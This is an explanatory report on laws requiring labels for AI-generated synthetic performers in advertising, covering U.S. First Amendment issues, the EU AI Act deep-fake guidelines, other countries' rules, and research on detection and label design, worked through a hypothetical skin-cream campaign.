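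The industry won some changes. The enacted bill covers only realistic figures that are made with generative AI and appear prominently, and it does not affect media companies until a court acts. TechNet still thought "prominently" was far too broad, and the bill lost the audio exemption that earlier drafts had contained. The bill passed easily anyway, with final votes of 66 to 7 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1050*, 2026).

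### Whether the First Amendment allows these labels

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Advertising gets less protection than political speech or art, but the government must still justify requiring advertisers to include specific words. How strong that justification must be depends on which of two Supreme Court tests applies.

The stricter test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which New York had banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. A court first checks that the advertising concerns something lawful and is not misleading, since states may ban misleading advertising. The government must then show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances it, and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but it lost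 on the last requirement because the ban also covered advertisements for efficient appliances.

*Zauderer* (1985) created an easier test for some compelled disclosures. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. A state may compel an advertiser to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its offer if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The theory is that an advertiser loses little by having to state a fact.

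The Supreme Court showed the limits of that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' and because abortion was a controversial topic. California had also ordered unlicensed clinics to say that they were unlicensed. This was a plain fact about the clinics, but the required statement was 29 words long and sometimes had to appear in as many as 13 languages. The Court thought it could overwhelm a short advertisement, and found that the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it.

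SB 1050's drafters clearly had these cases in mind, since the law states that the legislature intends the label to be "a purely factual commercial disclosure". Courts do not have to accept a legislature's description of its own law, but this one seems accurate. Karen is synthetic, and an advertiser can say so without taking a position on whether companies should use synthetic performers.

A recent case about another computer-related label supports the states. New York requires some sellers to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed retailers' First Amendment challenge to the requirement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reprints much of the opinion. The retailers said that the label made algorithms sound dangerous. Rakoff answered that the statement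 was true whenever the law required it, and that the retailers were speculating about how consumers would react. They also said that AI was controversial. He replied that people may argue about such pricing, but the fact that a seller uses it is not itself controversial, and sellers remain free to defend the practice.

Much of this reasoning applies to Karen. The company can put "this performance features a synthetic performer" on the screen and explain underneath that saving money on actors let it cut the price of the cream.

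The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) argues that *Zauderer* should not apply and that Rakoff chose the test too early in the case. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the label to a cigarette warning. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting New York. A Second Circuit ruling would bind the federal trial courts that would hear a challenge to section 396-b.

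In August 2026, another federal judge in New York applied *Zauderer* to a law that makes social media companies report their content-moderation policies. Arnold & Porter's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the opposite result in 2024 on a nearly identical California law. The disagreement matters less for synthetic performers because it concerned reports on how companies define hate speech and disinformation, which are much closer to political opinion than a statement that Karen is not human.

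California's AI laws have had mixed results in court. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block a law making AI companies disclose what they trained their models on. The developer xAI appealed. In 2024, however, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content. That law allowed AI-made parody only with a label so large that it would have filled the screen of the plaintiff's video. Political parody has far more protection than commercial advertising, but the case is still a warning about labels that leave no room for the message.

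*‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) describes an October lawsuit by the trade group NetChoice against California's mental-health warning for social media. *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that such warnings are unconstitutional because they make platforms express the government's subjective views about the platforms' dangers. That objection has little bearing on Karen's label, which contains no view about whether she is dangerous.

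The best argument against the synthetic-performer laws is probably that their labels do not describe the product. In *Zauderer* the missing information concerned what clients would pay, and Rakoff's case also concerned price. Karen's label describes how the company made its commercial, and buyers get the same cream at the same price whoever presents it. If a court accepted this argument, it would apply *Central Hudson*, and the states would need evidence that the labels directly serve a substantial interest. Advertisers could then reargue in court much of the debate over materiality that they lost in the legislature.

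Challengers could also cite a 1996 Second Circuit decision on a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The court held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify the requirement. The California committee's remark that consumers may wish to know whether a company uses real actors sounds a little like curiosity, as does requiring a label for a blurred pedestrian. Challengers could also quote the governors' comments about jobs to argue that preventing deception was not the real purpose.

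The states can persuasively reply that Karen's videos give the impression that a woman is talking, whereas the milk cartons did not suggest that the cows were untreated. The label corrects a false belief that the advertisement created, much as Ohio's rule did in *Zauderer*. Federal appeals courts in New York and California also allow factual labels that serve interests other than preventing deception, so mentioning jobs should not invalidate the requirement.

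A label is a small burden on a video advertisement. On radio, California's six-word example label takes about 2.4 seconds to read at 150 words a minute, or 16 percent of a 15-second spot. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule that required health warnings to fill 20 percent of the space in soda advertisements, because the evidence suggested that a smaller warning would work. A short radio spot might therefore be the best test case for a challenger, particularly as New York does not require labels on audio.

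Both laws are likely to survive as applied to a presenter like Karen, whom viewers take for a real woman and who delivers the sales message. New York's law is more vulnerable when applied to crowds and hands, and California's when applied to short audio. A court could reject those applications and leave the rest in force, since both laws have severability clauses. At the end of August 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against section 396-b and no guidance on it from New York's attorney general. Advertisers may be waiting for the Second Circuit to rule, or may have decided that adding a label costs less than suing.

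### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. President Trump tried to speed this up by signing an executive order against state AI regulation on December 11, 2025, within hours of Hochul's signing New York's bill. According to Croke Fairchild, the order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and makes some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" ones. People disagree about whether the order was aimed at laws like New York's, and it faces legal challenges itself.

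An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the skin-cream company must still comply. If the Justice Department sued New York, it would need a legal ground such as a conflict with federal law. Such a conflict is hard to find here, since labeling Karen breaks no FTC rule.

Legislation could make more difference. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably leave both label laws alone, because they regulate what advertisers publish, not how anyone develops a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws. If the final wording of that bill covered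 the *use* of AI as well as its development, section 396-b and SB 1050 could both be at risk.

Neither draft has any legal force, and a company that removed its labels hoping Congress would pass either one would break New York's law in the meantime. Even a broad federal statute might preserve state laws against false advertising, as federal laws often do. California placed SB 1050 within its false advertising law, so the state could argue that the bill regulates advertising and only incidentally AI. New York's section 396-b is also in a general advertising statute, first passed in 1965.

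## Deciding whether the European Union and other countries require a label

New York and California wrote their label laws for figures who resemble no one, whereas the EU's AI Act seems to cover figures who resemble someone. Article 50(4) requires a label on deep fakes, which Article 3(60) defines as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Karen Miller appears authentic, but the skin-cream company made sure she resembles no existing person, so on a literal reading the company might not have to label her.

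The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, disagrees. It published guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, 2026, thirteen days before the duty to label began to apply. Their full text, in the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), splits the definition into four criteria, and Karen meets all of them.

### The four criteria

The first criterion is resemblance, which must be "appreciable" under recital 134, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The business using the AI system must objectively compare the content's distinctive features with those of whatever it simulates. A replica of an actress can be compared with the actress, but Karen has no original, so she can only be compared with human beings in general. She meets the criterion because her face, voice and movements are convincingly human.

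The second criterion is the word "existing". The Commission thinks content meets it if it resembles someone who exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". A woman in her thirties with clear skin can plausibly exist, but a dragon or an elephant driving a car cannot. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, points out that the Commission's May draft said "can exist or could have existed". The group calls the new wording an expansion, although adding "plausibly" seems more likely to narrow the test slightly. Karen would meet either version. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), which discusses the draft, concluded that a fictitious but natural-looking person would be a deep fake even if nobody held rights in the face.

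The third criterion is that the content shows a person, object, place, entity or event. The Commission counts "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas" as persons. It also treats a voice as a personal characteristic, so both Karen's face and her voice are relevant.

The fourth criterion is met if content falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, including whether real people took part, while truthfulness concerns whether what it represents is correct. If Karen only reads out the genuine trial result, her video is truthful but not authentic, because no real woman was filmed. The company therefore cannot avoid the label by cutting the script down to true claims, although that might let it avoid a deception case in the United States.

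The test is how the content would appear to the audience the company could reasonably foresee, in the setting where that audience would see it, whether or not the company meant to fool anyone. The Commission deliberately does not use the "average" person as the standard. If older viewers are likely to see an advertisement for a rash cream and would take Karen for a real woman, that may be enough, even if most younger viewers would immediately recognise her as synthetic. The company does not have to consider people outside that audience who see the video because someone else passed it on.

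Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deep fake, but not all of it does, because audiences do not expect everything they see to be authentic. They know that films have computer-made backgrounds and special effects. The Commission does not apply this reasoning to "fully AI-generated actors", who affect what an audience thinks it is watching.

Applying the criteria to other versions of the campaign gives results that differ from those under the American laws.

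| Version of the advertisement | Deep fake, on the Commission's reading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Karen reads out the true trial result | Yes | She seems to be a real woman |
| Karen's voice alone, in a radio spot | Probably | Audio counts, and listeners would think a person was speaking |
| A talking jar praises the cream | No | Jars cannot talk |
| A real actress stands in an AI-generated bathroom | No, if the room does not mislead people about the cream | The background has little effect on what viewers believe |
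| A real actress holds a real jar, but AI makes the cream look smoother than it is | Yes | The image misleads people about the product |
| AI removes a rash from a real actress's arm | Probably | Viewers would take her skin as evidence |
| Artists build Karen with 3D software and no AI | No | The definition covers only AI-made or AI-altered content |

The radio spot would be exempt in New York. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, a German law firm's guide to the final guidelines, also says that even an "anonymous" voice could be a deep fake if it sounds realistic, though a robotic one would not. The edit to the actress's arm is harder to classify. The Commission generally treats cosmetic adjustments as minor, but it also considers their effect on viewers, so removing a rash in an advertisement for rash cream probably wouldn't count as minor.

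The definition of a deep fake does not cover written advertisements, but a second part of Article 50(4) can apply to them. It requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Commission officials exclude ordinary advertising copy from this rule, but not copy that makes health claims. An AI-written caption saying that the cream clears rashes might need its own label. The company can avoid this label by having someone with relevant knowledge check the substance of the caption, including its facts, and by taking editorial responsibility for publishing it.

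### Who must label, and since when

The duty falls on the deployer, the business that uses an AI system professionally and decides how to use it. The Commission does not count a company as a deployer if it only commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. This exclusion would not cover the skin-cream company, because it decided to have a synthetic presenter and also runs her.

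A deployer outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees that people in the EU will see the content. In the Commission's view, posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet meets this condition. An American company that buys advertisements only in New York and California but posts Karen's videos on a public Instagram account may therefore have to label the videos for viewers in the EU.

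The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that the duties apply from August 2, 2026. Makers of AI generators that were already on the market have extra time, until December 2, to add the required hidden, machine-readable marks to their output, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Deployers got no extension, and they cannot rely on the hidden marks because viewers must be able to see or hear a label without special tools.

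A deep fake generated before August 2 does not need a label retroactively. The Commission adds that text on matters of public interest needs a label if it is published on or after that date, even if AI wrote it earlier. It does not say the same about deep fakes, so a Karen video generated in July and first shown in September seems to be exempt. The company would gain little from relying on this, since it would have to label any scene it regenerates and prove when it made each remaining scene.

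The status of the guidelines was also in some doubt, because in July the Commission approved only their content. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready and made the guidelines applicable only from then. The official page, last updated on November 5, now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers 22 translations. The delay made little difference to advertisers, because the duty to label comes from the Act.

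### The lighter duty for artistic works

Article 50(4) sets a lighter disclosure duty for a deep fake in a film, programme or other work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. Reed Smith suggests that a notice at the start, accompanying information or end credits may be enough. Tilly Norwood's feature film is an obvious candidate for this lighter duty.

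Advertisers would like the same treatment. The Commission defines creative works as those that "involve creative choices". On its own, that definition would cover almost every commercial, including Karen's, since somebody invented her, wrote her lines and chose her bathroom. Barata Mir (2025) argued in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper for a technology industry association, for reading the categories broadly enough to include advertisements, to protect freedom of expression.

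The Commission relies on the word "evidently" to exclude most advertisements from the special rule for creative works. The audience must be able to recognize the content as art, satire or fiction from its style, where it appears and what people expect to find there. Content that is recognizably and purely informative or commercial does not qualify. A deep fake that is both informative and creative is treated as informative and needs the ordinary label.

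One of the Commission's examples of content that fails this test is a video of "a realistic synthetic influencer testing out a sponsored real product", focused solely on showing what the product does, which is very close to Karen. Another is a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product. The reasoning seems sound. A discreet notice is enough for a film because the audience already knows that the story is invented. Someone watching an influencer try a cream, however, thinks the test is real and may buy the cream because of the result, so they need to know that the test is invented.

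Some advertisements may still qualify for the lighter duty. Suppose the company makes a two-minute thriller in which Karen chases a jewel thief across Lisbon, and the jar appears only in the last shot. That is plainly fiction and could qualify. If Karen then turns to the camera and recites the trial result, the advertisement becomes mainly informative. Reed Smith thinks advertising is unlikely ever to qualify, and Gleiss Lutz would exclude simulated consumers even in a deliberately avant-garde campaign. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* is closer to the guidelines, which allow advertisements to qualify in "certain, specific situations". A virtual influencer with a continuing story may also qualify. Lil Miquela's invented social life might count as fiction today, but it would have been hard to call it *evidently* fictional before her creators explained what she was in April 2018.

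### Whether the text supports the Commission

The Commission's reading serves the purpose of Article 50, but it puts a lot of strain on one word.

Before the guidelines came out, EASA (2025), the alliance of Europe's advertising self-regulators, argued that a realistic but generic figure needs no label, because content cannot resemble an "existing" person unless somebody can identify that person. It added that "deepfake" ordinarily means showing a particular person doing or saying something they never did, and that the word "appreciably" in recital 134 means the resemblance must be striking. It also warned that if every advertisement had a label, people would stop noticing labels and might assume that anything unlabeled was true.

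Eight broadcasting and advertising-sales bodies, including the European Broadcasting Union, repeated the objection after seeing the draft. egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that replacing "existing" with "realistic" departs from the text and intent of Article 3(60). It also objects to judging content by its effect on the most easily misled viewer. The Commission kept both positions in the final guidelines.

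The critics could add that if "existing" only means "realistic", as the Commission reads it, the word is almost redundant, because content that falsely appears authentic is nearly always realistic already. Courts usually assume that each word in a statute is there for a reason.

The definition's wording offers a decent answer, though. It refers to "existing persons" in the plural and does not require anyone to be identifiable. EU legislators included that requirement in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which protects information about an "identified or identifiable natural person", but they left it out here. The German version, which BVDW's *Deepfakes* (2024) quotes, has "wirklichen Personen", or "real persons". This can also fit the Commission's reading, although it looks less favourable at first. People say that a good waxwork looks like a real person without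 having anyone in particular in mind, and Karen looks like a real person in that ordinary sense.

The stronger argument rests on the Act's purpose. Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, argues that a narrow, linguistic reading of "existing" would exclude synthetic media that the safeguards ought to cover, including media that depict no identifiable person. According to the Act's recitals, Article 50 aims to reduce deception, fraud and manipulation as well as impersonation, and only impersonation requires a real person. A buyer who believes Karen's rash is real is equally deceived whether or not she resembles a real person, and a literal reading would give fraudsters a reason to invent a doctor instead of copying one.

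Barata Mir takes a middle position. He accepts that a deep fake can show a virtual person who never existed, because resembling something is not the same as being identical to it. But he would require a label only where the content creates a risk of deception, which would exclude generic figures such as children running through an artificial landscape. This limit is attractive because it relies on false appearance, where the text is clearer. Karen would need a label because she asks people to believe her and buy something, but a blurred pedestrian would not.

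The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that they do not bind any court. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. That court regularly considers a law's purpose and context along with its wording, but it might hesitate to read a definition broadly when companies can be fined for misapplying it. It will probably accept the Commission's reading for a realistic presenter who speaks to viewers as a person, but is less likely to accept it for people who appear only in the background.

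*A unicorn on a rainbow*, a guide the German law firm Härting wrote before the final guidelines, said it was disputed whether virtual influencers not modeled on real people need a label, and advised labeling them to be safe. That is still good advice, because the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act in each country are likely to start from the Commission's reading, and a court ruling could take years. Even a successful argument based on the word "existing" might not be enough. Reed Smith warns that leaving out an AI disclosure could also be a misleading omission under EU consumer law, which doesn't use that word.

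### What triggers a label elsewhere

A legislature can avoid this argument by basing the label requirement instead on whether AI made the content, whether people can tell it from reality, or who is publishing it. China, South Korea, India and France have each tried one of these approaches, and none of their rules requires the figure to resemble a real person.

By contrast, Danish proposals from 2025 would give people exclusive control over realistic imitations of their appearance and voice, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), an international survey of rules on false information. Like the right of publicity, these proposals would give nobody a claim over Karen.

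| Place | Trigger | Who has the duty | People who do not exist | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI content that resembles "existing" persons and falsely appears authentic | The business using the AI | Covered, on the Commission's reading | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| China | AI generated the content | AI services, platforms and the users who post | Covered | In force since September 1, 2025 |
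| South Korea | AI output that is hard to tell from reality | Businesses that supply AI products or services | Covered | In force since January 22, 2026; the government announced a separate rule for advertisements in December 2025 |
| India | Content likely to seem indistinguishable from a natural person or real event | AI tools and platforms; users of large platforms must declare it | Covered | In force since February 20, 2026 |
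| France | An AI-made image representing a face or body | Commercial influencers | Covered | Law of June 9, 2023, amended in 2024 |

China has the broadest trigger for requiring a label. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content apply because of how someone made the content, regardless of whether Karen resembles or fools anybody. They require hidden marks in the file as well as labels people can notice. The duty to add noticeable labels builds on earlier rules for "deep synthesis", which list services that generate faces or imitate human voices. An AI service may give a user an unlabeled copy on request, but a user such as the skin-cream company must still declare the content as AI-generated when posting it.

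China also has stricter rules for selling. Since February 2026, anyone who uses an AI-generated figure to sell goods in a livestream has had to keep telling viewers that the figure is AI-generated, because people join and leave throughout the stream. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that would require prominent labels on "digital humans" more generally.

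The disclosure rule in South Korea's AI Basic Act fits Karen well, but it may not bind the company that advertises with her. The Act requires businesses that supply AI products or services to disclose AI output that is difficult to distinguish from reality, with a gentler form of notice for artistic works, much like the EU's. A company that uses another firm's generator to make an advertisement ordinarily counts only as a user. In December 2025 the Korean government tried to close this gap by announcing that it would require labels on AI-generated advertisements, largely in response to ones in which invented experts and fake celebrities recommended food and medicine. A company planning a Korean campaign needs to check whether that requirement has become law and in what form, because the AI Basic Act alone could leave it with no duty to label Karen.

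India's wording perhaps best solves the problem with "existing". Its 2026 amendment to the rules for internet intermediaries covers audio and visual content that appears real and portrays an individual or event in a way likely to seem indistinguishable from "a natural person or real-world event". Karen therefore has only to pass for a real person, even if she resembles no one in particular. Companies that offer tools for making such content must label it and embed lasting data about its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the post if it is. The advertiser mainly has to answer truthfully. This works well on a large platform but less well for a video on the company's own website, where no platform asks the question.

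France passed a law on commercial influencers in 2023 in response to influencers who misled their followers. It requires influencers who promote something with an AI-made image of a face or body to add the words "Images virtuelles" ("virtual images"). A separate label, "Images retouchées" ("retouched images"), covers photographs altered to change someone's face or figure. Both labels are required regardless of whose face is shown.

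The French rule covers only influencers, meaning people or companies that use their standing with an audience to promote things in return for payment or another benefit. Any duty would fall on whoever runs Karen's account. If the skin-cream company only buys advertising space for its 30 videos, it is an ordinary advertiser and probably outside the French rule, though still subject to the AI Act. If Karen's account attracts 200,000 followers and a sunscreen brand pays the skin-cream company for a post, the company looks much more like an influencer, and that post would need the French wording as well.

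## Writing and placing a label that people notice

Karen Miller's videos need a label in New York and, under the Commission's interpretation, in the EU. California will also require one from January. None of the three laws specifies the label's size, position or duration, so the skin-cream company has to design it. The design matters because many viewers will not realize on their own that Karen is synthetic.

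### How well people do without a label

The most relevant test used videos of one person speaking, often straight to the camera, as Karen does. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0 percent of the real videos but only 52.6 percent of the AI-generated ones, an average of about 64 percent. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which used historical scenes, film clips and landscapes, 87 people scored a similar 60 percent.

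The students caught about three-quarters of the clips from two commercial generators, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2 percent of the clips that one open-source model made by animating the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake almost as often, 24.0 percent of the time.

Studies conflict on how well people can spot AI-generated faces in still images. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to judge 20 portraits each, and they averaged 85.2 percent. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, gave 165 people a similar task, and they averaged 54 percent. Part of the gap may come from the mix of pictures, since two-thirds of Kim and Kim's pool was AI-made and someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67 percent. Pavão also deliberately chose difficult cases. Both results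 could be right if typical AI portraits from 2025 were fairly easy to spot and carefully selected ones were not. An advertiser that generates a hundred faces and keeps the best is probably publishing images closer to Pavão's.

Kim and Kim also found that accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. That adds up to 18 points between the ages of 30 and 60, compared with about 7 points on computers. If the company tests its label only on young staff using large monitors, it will overestimate how well the label works.

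Voices are hard to judge too. In Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people played an online listening game. The players identified 71.2 percent of the fake voices, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services, which a company is most likely to use. They correctly identified 64.1 percent of the real voices, down from 72.7 percent in a similar test in 2021. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used excerpts from simulated scam calls, listeners scored below chance.

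An invented voice may be easier to spot than a clone. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 50 British listeners each. Listeners took invented voices for human 41 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for real speakers. In a separate experiment, the figures were 58 percent for clones and 62 percent for real speakers, which was not a statistically significant difference. Listeners nevertheless rated the invented voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones. The tests took place in October 2024, and newer voices are probably more convincing.

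People in all these tests knew that some of the material was fake and were trying to spot it. Someone scrolling past an advertisement isn't looking for fakes, so these scores probably overstate how many viewers would recognize Karen as synthetic. Sound might help viewers, though. The students in the video test had none, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that combinations of video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone.

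AI agents seem even easier to recognize in live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5 percent of participants said they had realized within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI agent. But the researchers revealed that it was an AI by asking how long participants took to realize it, and a live agent cannot discard its bad takes as an advertiser can.

### What disclosure does to clicks and trust

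The best evidence on advertising comes from how people responded to real advertisements. NYU Stern reports that telling consumers an advertisement was made with generative AI cut its click-through rate, the share of viewers who click, by 31.5 percent. An advertisement that would have drawn 200 clicks from 10,000 viewers would draw about 137 with the disclosure. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, this figure comes from the study's field test. The same researchers found that advertisements created entirely by AI outperformed human-made ones, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain the drop.

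A much larger study, *AI in disguise*, had no labels but suggests the same. It covered more than 16 billion showings of display ads by over 7,000 advertisers. Ads with AI-generated images had a higher click rate than those with human-made images, but only if the AI images did not look like AI. The Technical University of Munich, where some of the researchers work, adds that consumers often struggled to tell which images were AI-generated. An advertiser therefore has a commercial reason to make Karen look human and her label hard to see.

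Laboratory studies mostly measure what people say they think. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, which found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even by participants who already suspected it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews experiments on AI labels, reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

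Other effects are weaker. *Unspectacular Feed* describes one experiment in which a label did not significantly change how much people said they would engage with a post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that labels made people think the content was less accurate but had few other effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that arguments for policy proposals changed readers' minds about as much whether or not they thought an AI had written them.

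None of these experiments tested virtual influencers separately, so the results may not apply to them. Many of Lil Miquela's followers already know she is computer-generated and would learn nothing from a label. If Karen had gained her followers by posing as a real woman with a garden and a rash, the same label could end a relationship that some of them valued.

### Whether buyers care that Karen is synthetic

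Clicks fell 31.5 percent when people learned that AI was involved. This change in behavior is the strongest evidence that the use of a synthetic persona for Karen is material under the FTC's test.

But that test measured clicks rather than purchases, and its label described how the advertiser made the advertisement. People may have minded the missing human, or they may have doubted that the product looked like its picture, which is a sensible worry about skin cream whoever presents it. To separate these explanations, the company could show one group a label saying that AI generated the bathroom and another group a label saying that AI generated the woman. If only the second label reduced sales, buyers would seem to care about Karen herself.

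The persuasion study's result may not hold for videos that use Karen's skin as proof that the cream works, which weakens it as evidence against materiality. Participants read arguments that they could judge for themselves, but viewers cannot check Karen's complexion in the same way. The study's label also described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have reassured participants.

### Label fatigue and the credibility of unlabeled videos

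Advertisers warn that people will stop noticing labels that appear everywhere. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that TechNet's coalition made this argument against an early version of SB 1050, which required 55 characters of text close to the performer.

The warning is plausible, since most people have learned to dismiss cookie notices without reading them. But experiments that show people a few labels in one sitting cannot show what happens after a year of seeing them daily. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program that advised the drafters of the EU's labeling code, cites evidence that people ignore warnings containing too much information. That is a good reason to keep labels short, but it does not show that people ignore short labels when they see many of them. If fatigue sets in, the 31.5 percent drop in clicks may shrink as people get used to labels.

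The evidence is better for the opposite worry, that unlabeled content gains credibility. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this "implied truth" effect: when only some items carry a warning, people believe the others more, even after someone explains how the labeling works. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The labels also made people doubt true claims that came with a labeled AI image.

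TechNet's narrower rule would have reduced the number of labels but left more synthetic people unlabeled. If viewers come to rely on labels, they would be more likely to mistake the unlabeled ones for humans. This seems the greater danger, at least for presenters who ask viewers to buy something.

The company should therefore label all 30 videos. If it labeled only 29, the remaining one would seem to show a real woman. It should also expect the label to make some viewers doubt the true trial result, and should respond by giving them a short link to the trial data rather than by removing the label.

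### What the European code asks for

*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced detailed design rules on June 10. The Code is voluntary, but the law firm Bird & Bird expects authorities to use it to interpret the AI Act's labeling duty. The firm advises companies that have not signed to use the Code as a baseline and record why they depart from it.

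The main element of a label on visible content must be the letters "AI" in capitals. A company can use another language's abbreviation if national law rules out English. The Code encourages companies to say whether AI generated the content or only modified it. The Commission offers free icons for both cases, plus a basic one. When it tested designs on users in several EU countries, people were better at noticing and understanding icons that included a word such as "modified", as CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* also reports.

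Under the Code, viewers must be able to recognize the label immediately, without tapping anything or paying sustained attention. The label should be part of the picture, or appear to be, stand clear of other text, and remain visible against any background. In a video, it must appear at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. The Code encourages companies to show it throughout.

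The final version of the AI Office's first Code of Practice calls for a label to stay up long enough for people to notice it under normal conditions, but sets no minimum number of seconds. An early draft would have allowed an icon to appear for as little as five seconds in artistic works, according to BCLP's *The AI Office has published its first Code of Practice* (2026).

A spoken notice alone is not enough for a video, because many people watch with the sound off. For radio and other audio, the Code requires a short spoken notice at the beginning, in the language of the broadcast or in English. Longer or live audio should repeat the notice at intervals where appropriate. Companies must also consider people with disabilities, for example by using strong contrast and making the label readable by screen readers. They should take account of older audiences and sensitive subjects such as medicine,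 both relevant to a rash cream.

Using the Commission's icon does not guarantee compliance. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) gives examples of labels that would fail, including a barely visible icon, a note in the page footer and a label that appears for only a second.

### Choosing the words

California's wording and the EU's "AI" can appear in the same label, but neither satisfies both rules alone.

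| Wording | What viewers learn | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | AI had some part in the video | Meets it | Probably fails |
| "AI-generated" | AI made the content, though perhaps not the woman | Meets it if "AI" stands out | Doubtful |
| "This performance features a synthetic performer" | The presenter is artificial, if they understand the phrase | Lacks "AI" | Meets it |
| "No human performer is depicted" | Nobody on screen is a human performer | Lacks "AI" | Meets it |
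| "This person does not exist" | The woman is invented | Lacks "AI" | Doubtful |

"This person does not exist" is the clearest of these because it directly corrects the viewer's mistake. Its meaning is close to California's second example, but California requires wording "substantially similar" to its examples, and a company gains little by using a label that may not qualify.

The label "AI" is the easiest to fit on a screen but the least informative, since it could mean that software adjusted the lighting. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people using a chatbot. A basic AI label had no detectable effect, while more specific warnings slightly lowered trust. The basic label should be more informative on Karen's video, because people already know that a chatbot is AI, but a specific label still seems better.

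"No human performer is depicted" is shorter than California's other example. It would suit a video that shows only Karen, but would be confusing if the video included photographs of Dana, the real customer whose rash cleared up, because Dana is human even if she is not a performer.

A company may also want to explain why it used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that people reacted better to AI-generated news pictures when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. If Dana wanted to tell her story without showing her face, the company could truthfully say so. It should not claim a privacy reason if it used AI to avoid paying an actress.

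### Where labels go missing

Even a well-worded label doesn't help if viewers never see it. Suppose the company posts one of its videos on Instagram and puts "#AI" at the end of the caption, after eleven other hashtags. Few people read that far, and those who do might think the tag means the video is about AI, since people also use it that way.

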